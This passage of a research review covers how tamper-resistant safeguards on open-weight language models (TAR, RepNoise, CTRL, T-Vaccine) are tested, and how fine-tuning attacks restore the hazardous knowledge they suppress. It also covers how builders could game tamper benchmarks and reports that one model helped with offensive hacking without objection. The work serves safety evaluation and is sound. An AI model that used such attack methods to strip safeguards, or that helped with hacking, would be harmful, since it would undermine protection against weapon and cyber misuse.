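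They then had a language model read the question, the options and the full answer, and decide which option the TAR model had chosen. The TAR model's score rose to 24%. Of the 27-point gap between the two models, about 6 points came from the format and about 21 from wrong answers. (The paper's main text attributes 8 points to format, but the detailed figures imply 6.) Failing to follow a simple instruction is also a loss for users, though a less serious one than not knowing the answer.

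This check mattered much less for other models. The simple program and the language model agreed on 98.4% of answers across the models and attacks that Hossain and colleagues checked. The simple program is therefore adequate for most models, but its results can be misleading when a safeguard has disrupted how a model writes.

### Harmless questions about biology

Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 basic biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked by hand that none would help anyone make a weapon. The second TAR model often answered these with nonsense. When asked to define enzymes, it wrote a jumble of words in several languages, then repeated the same numeral over and over.

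They measured the damage by calculating how well GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, could predict the text of each answer. This measure is called perplexity. For an answer with N tokens, it is

exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that GPT-2 gives to token i after processing the tokens before it. If GPT-2 gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Fluent text usually has a low perplexity and gibberish a high one.

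The average was 3.8 for the ordinary model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second. In three other prompt formats, the second TAR model averaged between 45.0 and 91.6, while the ordinary model averaged between 3.4 and 6.0.

These averages show that something had gone badly wrong, but not how often. An average of 16.4 could mean that every answer was rather odd, or that 90 answers were normal, with a perplexity of 4, and ten were gibberish, with a perplexity of 128.

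Perplexity also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. Fluent false answers and repetitive text score well because they are easy to predict, while a correct answer full of rare technical terms may score badly. In one format, the first TAR model averaged 2.4, a better score than the ordinary model's 5.8, but that doesn't mean it gave better answers. Perplexity is more commonly used to measure how well a model itself predicts a standard text, and Rosati and colleagues call that measure an indirect proxy for how the model will behave. To find out how much harmless biology the TAR model had lost, someone would need to grade its answers for accuracy.

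The damage is not surprising, because the forget set that Tamirisa and colleagues used included ordinary cellular biology, which covers enzymes. The second model probably did worse than the first because cleaning the retain set also removed examples that may have kept harmless answers intact.

### More help with other harmful requests

The biosecurity version of TAR is meant to suppress hazardous knowledge, not to change which requests the model refuses. But Qi and colleagues found that both released models complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests, before anyone had attacked them.

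| Test | Ordinary model | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

On HEx-PHI, the second TAR model's answers to about 62 of 330 requests received the most harmful grade, compared with 14 for the ordinary model. These figures also favour TAR, because Qi and colleagues again tried two prompt formats and reported the less harmful result.

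They suspect that TAR's training overwrote part of the model's earlier refusal training, as harmless fine-tuning can. This probably matters more to ordinary users than to attackers, who can easily remove refusals. A company that built a chatbot on the second TAR model would get better protection against questions about biological weapons, but its chatbot would be more willing to help with fraud or harassment. A tester who looked only at WMDP would have seen only the first change.

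The version of TAR designed to strengthen refusals has a similar problem. Before any attack, it complied with about twice as many harmful requests as the ordinary model and scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, compared with the ordinary model's 8.1. Tamirisa and colleagues say that behaviour before an attack was not their priority. They suggest combining TAR with a safeguard that works well before an attack, such as Circuit Breaking. In their tests, Circuit Breaking cut compliance to 1.4% before the attacks and left the MT-Bench score at 8.0, but compliance rose to 84.8% afterwards. Combining the two might keep the strengths of both, but it could also combine their side effects.

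Tamirisa and colleagues argue that the model has kept most of its usefulness, because its score of 6.3 still beats those of some fairly capable open-weight models. They leave a fuller study of its abilities to later work. MT-Bench alone is weak evidence of this, since the biosecurity models' conversation scores fell only moderately while their mathematics scores collapsed. The two groups' MT-Bench scores are not directly comparable, because the same ordinary model got 8.1 from one group and 6.8 from the other.

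### Harmless fine-tuning

Many people download open-weight models to adapt them to their own work. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained two TAR models on economics text, accuracy on economics questions rose by four to five points and both safeguards held.

This shows that the models could still learn something, but it doesn't meet Rosati and colleagues' standard. Tamirisa and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary model trained on the same data, so their results don't show whether TAR made learning slower or less effective. Some of the improvement may also have been economics knowledge that the model regained, since the biosecurity safeguard had already lowered its general knowledge by 12.6 points. The test was multiple-choice, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model could write a coherent paragraph about economics.

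The evidence for RepNoise is better. Its developers trained the safeguarded model and an ordinary model on the same five harmless tasks, which is the comparison needed to test trainability, and the two did equally well.

Tamirisa and colleagues also warn that users must keep material resembling the forget set out of their training data, or the fine-tuned model may perform poorly. They acknowledge that this could make TAR harder to use. Anyone working in biology could find the warning very hard to follow, because the forget set includes so much ordinary cell biology. Users would also need to know what to exclude, and a developer may have good reasons not to tell them. Tamirisa and colleagues kept their chemistry forget set private.

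The experiment with TAR's retain set showed that biology text can also restore hazardous knowledge. A biologist who fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose might damage it or remove its safeguard, depending on which passages are in the data.

### Side effects of other safeguards

Some safeguards avoid severe damage to the model. Hossain and colleagues tested four other safeguarded versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all released by the safeguards' inventors, and each still scored at least 40% on MMLU-Pro. But these four versions had little or no protection against deliberate tampering.

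CTRL and T-Vaccine, two of the safeguards that Hossain and colleagues rebuilt, badly damaged the models but gave little protection. On two Llama models, they lowered MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, below the 10% expected from guessing. After deliberate attacks, the average harmfulness score was still at least 0.70.

CTRL rewrites training examples to make a model safer. Hossain and colleagues trained a model with it, but the model kept repeating an answer from one of the worked examples in the prompt instead of answering the question. To find out why, they trained another copy on the same data mixture without CTRL's rewriting. That copy behaved the same way, and in a version of the test without worked examples it scored 3%, compared with 8% for the CTRL model. The damage therefore seems to have come from the data or the training settings rather than the rewriting, which a tester could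 easily have blamed without the second copy.

The T-Vaccine model copied worked examples from the prompt, stopped before giving an answer, or answered incorrectly. Without examples, it also refused too many harmless questions. T-Vaccine's inventors had measured usefulness after further fine-tuning on particular tasks, so they may not have intended the model to be useful before that, but it is nearly useless as a ready-made assistant.

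Filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data appears to do much less damage to the rest of the model. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Their method never trains a finished model to produce noise, so it shouldn't cause the garbled answers seen with TAR. It is more likely to leave gaps in the model's knowledge of harmless biology, because a filter that removes documents containing certain technical terms will also remove some legitimate science.

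Some newer methods try to slow harmful training by changing the shape of the loss. One approach increases the condition number, roughly the ratio between the loss's sharpest and gentlest curvature, because a high ratio slows ordinary training methods. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* analysed this approach for simple linear models. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) argues that curvature alone isn't enough, because the attacker's loss can still fall quickly if the slope near the released weights is steep. Its method, BECON, therefore also tries to place the model where the slope for harmful training is shallow.

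BECON's developers report that it largely preserves both usefulness and trainability. If so, it would avoid the worst of TAR's side effects. But the summary of the TAR paper also says that the method preserves "benign capabilities", and later tests found side effects that this statement didn't cover. BECON would need similar tests of written answers, related harmless subjects and other safety behaviour before anyone could say that its side effects are small.

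### How damage can look like safety

A low hazard score is evidence of a good safeguard only if the model can still do other things. A model that can't write a coherent sentence won't give anyone instructions for a weapon. Tamirisa and colleagues note that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting all the weights with noise.

TAR looks selective on multiple-choice tests. Before any attack, the second biosecurity model kept about 7% of the ordinary model's margin above guessing on hazardous biology, but about 70% on unrelated subjects. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test that requires written answers, it kept only 6% of the ordinary model's score. Much of the apparent selectivity might disappear if hazardous and harmless questions both required written answers.

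Scores for harmful answers can mislead in the same way, because StrongREJECT measures the quality of the answers as well as whether the model refuses. Suppose two models each refuse 10% of harmful requests and answer the other 90%. If the ordinary model's answers have an average quality of 0.9, its StrongREJECT score is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If a safeguard has damaged the other model and lowered the average quality of its answers to 0.6, that model's score is about 0.54. The second model looks much safer, although both refuse equally often.

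A model that a safeguard has made less capable is safer in one sense, because poor instructions are less useful to a criminal. But a developer could get the same benefit by releasing a smaller model, which would be cheaper to run. An attacker might also recover good answers with a little more training, because repairing a damaged ability may be easier than building it from nothing.

Treating a very low general score as proof that a model is harmless would be the opposite mistake. The CTRL and T-Vaccine models scored below guessing on MMLU-Pro before the attack, yet graders found their harmful answers after it fairly specific and convincing. The attack may have repaired some of the damage, the low scores may partly reflect the models' habit of copying examples, or the answers may have sounded better than they were.

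### Comparing safeguards at equal cost

Safeguards often have a setting that trades usefulness for protection. In TAR, this setting is the weight on the tamper-resistance loss. Tamirisa and colleagues tried two values for the biosecurity model and also tested two ordinary unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU.

| Safeguard | General knowledge before attack | Loss from safeguard | Hazardous biology after attack |
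|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | – | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 1.5 points | 64.9% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 1.8 points | 61.3% |
| TAR, lower weight | 62.5% | 4.8 points | 39.9% |
| TAR, published weight | 54.7% | 12.6 points | 35.2% |

Compared with no safeguard, TAR with the lower weight reduced general knowledge by 4.8 points and hazardous accuracy after attack by 30.6 points. The published weight reduced general knowledge by another 7.8 points, but hazardous accuracy by only another 4.7. Many developers would probably prefer the lower weight, if these averages reflect how well the two versions resist a serious attacker.

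The table doesn't show whether TAR is a better method than LLMU, because TAR lowers general ability more at both settings. For a fair comparison, a tester could decide in advance how much general ability a safeguard may remove, such as five points, then find each method's best settings within that limit and attack the resulting models equally hard. LLMU might do better if its developers could give up the full five points, or it might gain very little. When Deeb and Roger made RMU much stronger, retraining still recovered a lot of the suppressed knowledge.

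Poor settings can make a safeguard look more damaging to a model's general ability than it needs to be. When Hossain and colleagues tuned two safeguards against a weak attack, the models lost less general ability than with the default settings in five of six cases. Booster, for example, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points with its default settings and by 8 after tuning. The smaller loss was a side effect, since they had chosen the settings for how well they reduced harmful answers after the attack.

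The result also depends on how the tester measures damage to the model's other abilities. The version of TAR with the lower weight lost less on MMLU, but that score doesn't show whether it could still do school mathematics. If the limit on this damage applied to every ability users need, rather than to an average or a single test, a safeguard that preserved multiple-choice answers but ruined other abilities would fail.

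## What a sound evaluation would require

Many of the faults in the tests of RepNoise and TAR would have been cheap to avoid. Qi and colleagues turned them into a checklist for future testers:

1. Repeat each attack with several random seeds and report the worst result.
2. Use attack programs that many people already use and have tested.
3. Limit the claim to attacks that the safeguard can reliably withstand, or test a wide range of attacks within the stated threat model.
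4. Run a broad set of common usefulness and safety tests to look for side effects.
5. Be cautious about claiming that a model has "unlearned" something. Change the prompt format, and fine-tune the model on unrelated data, to see whether the knowledge comes back.

The checklist contains no numbers, so a tester still has to decide how many seeds or settings are enough. It also leaves out some necessary steps: fixing the attacker's budget, running the same attacks on a model without the safeguard, publishing the materials and letting an outsider repeat the work. Qi and colleagues also call for adaptive attacks, though not in the checklist.

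### Before the first attack

A sound evaluation starts with the threat model, because everything else depends on it. The tester writes down which kinds of tampering the claim about the safeguard covers and what resources the attacker has. Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure attacks in tokens, steps, computing power or effort, which makes results hard to compare. Processor hours, the amount of specialist data and days of expert work are more useful units than steps, because an attacker has to pay for them.

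The tester should also define success in advance, including how much general ability an attacked model may lose. Publishing these decisions before the tests prevents a builder from narrowing the claim after a failure, or from deciding case by case whether a partial recovery counts. It doesn't prevent a builder from choosing an unrealistic limit, such as 500 steps when attackers can run more.

The checklist should also include baselines. The tester measures the ordinary and safeguarded models before any attack, then runs every attack on both. This exposes attacks too weak to work on any model. But it can miss a flawed training program that works on ordinary models and fails on safeguarded ones, as RepNoise's original program did.

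The baselines also affect the cap on lost ability. Measuring losses from the safeguarded model's own score lets badly damaged models pass. But if losses are measured from the ordinary model's score, a safeguard that has already ruined the model will push every attacked copy over the cap, so no attack will count as a success and the safeguard will look unbreakable. A better evaluation would limit the damage that the safeguard itself may do, and reject any safeguard that exceeds the limit before spending money on attacks.

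### Finding attacks that work

The tester then searches for good settings for each kind of attack, using a standard training program as the second item recommends. This catches failures caused by faulty code or badly chosen settings, but it can't find an attack outside the search, such as the gentle start that let Qi and colleagues break TAR. Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench software allows such a start, but its standard search doesn't vary it.

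A search over many settings can also favour models that happen to do well on the test questions, so the tester should choose the best attack with one set of questions and score it with another. Wallace and colleagues did something similar in their cybersecurity tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss. They trained on easier hacking exercises, used a separate public collection to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level exercises for the final score.

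The evaluation should next include adaptive attacks, in which someone who wants the safeguard to fail studies how it works, reads the training records from failed attacks and designs new ones. This is the best way to catch a safeguard that merely disrupts standard training. The value of the test depends on the attacker's skill and time, so the tester should report both. A week of failed attempts by one student is much weaker evidence that a safeguard works than three months of failed attempts by an experienced team.

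The tester should then rerun the best version of each attack with new seeds, after checking that the seeds change the order of the data. The run from the search shouldn't count towards the success rate. If 40 settings each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds in the search is 98.5%. The winning setting will appear to work every time because the tester has run it only once, but thirty new runs of that setting would give about three successes.

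These repeats can't recover a good setting that the search rejected after one unlucky run. Their results also apply only to the copy of the model that the tester attacked.

### Measuring the result

The fifth item applies to any test that claims a model has lost knowledge. The tester should use several prompt formats, read full answers as well as answer letters, and try training on unrelated text. A second grader is a useful addition, because graders can disagree about whether a safeguard helps at all. Hossain and colleagues scored attacked models with GPT-4o-mini and again with a small model trained for the purpose. These are the average harmfulness scores after deliberate attacks:

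| Model | GPT-4o-mini | Small trained grader |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| The same model with CRL | 0.85 | 0.70 |

CRL made no difference to harmfulness according to the first grader, but reduced it by 0.06 according to the second. Results from different sets of harmful requests also agree only partly. Changes in models' StrongREJECT scores after tampering had correlations of between 0.54 and 0.71 with changes on three other safety tests.

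Using several measures shows whether a result depends on one prompt or one grader, but all the measures can share a weakness. For example, none of these graders checks whether harmful instructions would work.

Testing for side effects, the fourth item, requires both written tasks and multiple-choice questions. It should also cover harmless questions close to the hazardous subject, other kinds of harmful request, and harmless fine-tuning. General-knowledge tests are a poor substitute for some of these. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, changes in MMLU-Pro scores after tampering did not correlate with changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. A developer who restricts knowledge of biological weapons would therefore need to test biology directly. Even a long list of tests will miss damage to abilities that nobody thought to test.

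### Letting other people check

The builders should publish the safeguarded model, the code for the tests and the score of every run. Qi and colleagues could find the missing shuffling in RepNoise's tests and the seed problem in TAR's only because both teams had released their code and models. Those teams had worked with the code for months without noticing how these problems affected their results. Publication helps only if someone has the time and money to check the work.

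An outside retest is therefore a separate step, and it is the best protection against the builders' blind spots, such as testing only the attacks they already know how to stop. Outsiders make mistakes too, so they should show their results to the builders before publishing, as Qi and colleagues did. Outsiders also need permission to test. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

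### What it costs

TamperBench is a reasonable starting point for estimating how many runs a full test would need. Trying nine attacks with 40 settings each would take 360 runs. Repeating the best setting for each attack 30 times would add 270, for a total of 630 runs on one model. If an attack fails in all 30 repeats, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

At the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks, a 1,000-step run on a model of similar size takes 1.7 hours on two high-end graphics processors, so 630 runs would take about 45 days. A tester with 32 processors could finish in three days. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor hour, the training would cost about $6,400. Scoring the models, designing adaptive attacks and paying people to check answers would cost extra, and the checkers would probably cost more than the processors.

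This estimate assumes that all nine attacks use the same amount of compute, but TamperBench's attack on internal representations uses seven to eight times as much as a fine-tuning run. Running it the full 70 times would take as much compute as 490 to 560 fine-tuning runs, or about half of the total compute budget.

The ordinary model needs the same set of runs, which doubles the total for a single safeguard. When several safeguards start from the same model, testers can share the ordinary model's runs. Testing five safeguards and one ordinary model would take 3,780 runs, compared with 6,300 if five teams each tested the ordinary model separately.

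There are several ways to save money on each model:

| Design | Runs | What the tester gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Nine attacks, 40 settings and 30 repeats each | 630 | – |
| The same search, but 30 repeats of only the three strongest attacks | 450 | Reliable success rates for the other six |
| The same search, but 10 repeats of each attack | 450 | Precision: ten failures leave a success rate of up to 26% possible |
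| Four attacks, 40 settings and 30 repeats each | 280 | Weaknesses that only the other five attacks would expose |
| Nine attacks with settings borrowed from the ordinary model, 30 repeats each | 270 | Settings that matter only on the safeguarded model |

The last design is the most likely to give a false pass. A safeguard such as TAR changes how the model responds to training, so an attacker may need settings that would bring no advantage on an ordinary model. The design is still tempting because the tester has to search for settings on the ordinary model anyway.

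Shortening the search runs has a similar flaw. TAR usually holds for about 500 steps, so if the tester had stopped each attack after 250, nearly all of them would have looked like failures, and the tester would have had no good way to choose between them.

It is safer to cut the number of repeats, and best to match the amount of testing to the question. A tester who wants to know whether a claim of complete resistance is false can stop at the first clearly successful attack, which may come on the first day. A builder who wants to claim that a safeguard works has to keep testing through a long series of failed attacks.

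All of these designs are too expensive to run on the largest models. Hossain and colleagues ran only a shorter search, with one or two attacks, on each of their two largest models. That was enough to show that both were vulnerable, but if the attacks had failed, such a small test would have been weak evidence of safety.

### Shared benchmarks and adaptive attacks

Qi and colleagues ask for both standardised tests and attacks designed against each safeguard, but these two requests are in tension. If every safeguard faces the same attacks with the same scoring, readers can compare the results, and a builder can't leave out an inconvenient attack. But a builder who knows the attacks in advance can tune the safeguard to resist just those attacks.

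This risk is greater for tamper resistance than for most benchmarks because some safeguard methods train the model against simulated attacks. A developer could train against the benchmark's nine attacks and get an excellent score without making the model much harder to attack in other ways. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests gives developers a reason to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. A common test would leave less room for this, but it would also give developers a fixed set of attacks to train against.

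Keeping some of the attacks secret would make it harder for builders to tune their safeguards to the test. But outsiders couldn't check whether the secret attacks were any good, and builders could still learn about them gradually by submitting one version after another. A trusted organisation could limit the number of submissions, but somebody would have to run that organisation and pay for it.

Adaptive attacks are designed after the safeguard is built, so developers can't train against them in advance. But their results are hard to compare. If one team breaks safeguard A in a week and another fails to break safeguard B in a month, B may be stronger, or the second team may be less skilled. Although the attacks will differ, testers could have the same number of people, ideally the same people, attack each safeguard for the same time with the same access and computing power.

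The benchmark is best used as a minimum. A safeguard that fails it needs no further testing, which saves skilled attackers' scarce time. One that passes goes on to adaptive testing, and any new attack that works is added to the benchmark for later safeguards. This would make the benchmark harder over time, but scores from different years would be comparable only if someone retested the older models.

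### How much of the attack to publish

Other researchers need details to verify a test, but attackers can use the same details. Wallace and colleagues described OpenAI's attacks on gpt-oss only in general terms and kept the fine-tuned weights private. They argue that a general description gives attackers little help and that the benefits of openness outweigh the risk. Qi and colleagues published their code, as did Hossain and colleagues.

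Both choices are defensible, because the materials differ in how much they would help an attacker. A tampered model is ready to use, so publishing one would leave an attacker with no work to do. Specialist data on weapons may be the hardest thing for an attacker to get. Reporting that an ordinary training program breaks a safeguard is much less sensitive, because most attackers would try such a program first.

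A tester could therefore publish the kinds of attack, the budget, the number of runs and every score, while giving the hazardous data and tampered weights only to vetted researchers. Most readers would then have to trust those researchers. An outside organisation also needs enough access to repeat the attack. SecureBio helped to score OpenAI's fine-tuned model, which is a useful check on the scores but doesn't show whether a better attack would have produced a more dangerous model.

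Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the maker first, so that users can install a fix before the flaw becomes public. With an open-weight model, this works only before release, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Delaying disclosure after release gives less protection and leaves companies and regulators relying on a broken safeguard.

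### Two ways to word the same result

Suppose a builder runs the 630-run protocol on a safeguard against hazardous biology knowledge. In the repeats, eight of the attacks leave the model at an average accuracy of 28%. LoRA brings it to 62% in four runs out of 30 and leaves it at 29% in the rest. The builder could write:

> Our safeguard withstands extensive tampering. Across 270 attack runs, average accuracy on hazardous questions was 29%, close to random guessing.

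The average is correct, but a reader would not guess that one of the most common attacks sometimes works. A better version would be:

> LoRA fine-tuning for 1,000 steps restored accuracy to 62% in 4 of 30 runs (95% confidence interval for the success rate: 4% to 31%). The model without the safeguard scores 70%. Eight other attacks failed in all 30 runs, so each could still have a success rate of up to 9.5%. We searched 40 settings per attack and did not test model merging or pruning. The safeguard lowers the score on school mathematics from 74% to 66%. These results do not show that the model has lost the knowledge.

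The second version is longer and makes the safeguard look weaker, but a developer can use it. At the observed rate, an attacker would need 7.5 LoRA runs on average. If each run takes 3.4 processor hours, the safeguard raises the average computing time for a working attack from 3.4 to about 26 processor hours, and the cost from roughly $10 to $77 at the price assumed earlier. That would hardly deter anyone who wanted to build a weapon. The safeguard might still be worthwhile against accidents, provided its builder had tested harmless fine-tuning separately.

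### What developers report

Few developers publish anything close to this. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten of the most widely downloaded open-weight model families released between January and October 2025, one from each organisation. Six developers described some effort to make the training data safer, in anything from a sentence or two to a full section. None of the ten mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing a tampered model.

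Casper and colleagues add that, as far as they know, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had published adversarial fine-tuning tests run before release. They studied what companies disclosed, so some developers may have run tests without reporting them, but unpublished tests are of little help to someone deciding whether to rely on a model.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises, while trying to keep general coding skills. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights more capable of cyberattacks than any existing AI.

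Moonshot also trained a similar version without these measures, which is the kind of baseline a tester needs. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, that version scored 90.5% and the restricted one 81.0%. The predecessor scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The measures therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have shown, or 9.5 of 57.5 points.

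These scores were measured before any attack, so they don't show how much hacking skill someone could restore by fine-tuning the model. There is some reason to expect that it could be a lot. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3 and different mainly in its later training. If so, the model would still have whatever the base had learned about hacking, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lack the biology knowledge that was filtered out.

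Maier also notes that Moonshot made the announcement in a launch post, not a technical report, and that nobody outside the company could check the figures without the weights. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4, which would let outsiders attack the model. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, hundreds of times the size of the models in most tampering research, so few universities could afford even the cheapest design in the table above. They would also have no unrestricted version for comparison unless Moonshot shared it.

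Governments can do some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested the earlier Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking tasks, which it did without objection. An attacker would therefore not have needed to remove any refusals to get help with those tasks.

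Even a well-funded test can be imprecise. NIST, the US standards agency, gives Kimi K3's overall cyber score a wider margin of error than other models' scores because the score comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. If a model could only pass or fail each task, a score of 50% would have a margin of about 15 points either way. A difference the size of Moonshot's 9.5 points would be hard to confirm with so few tasks.
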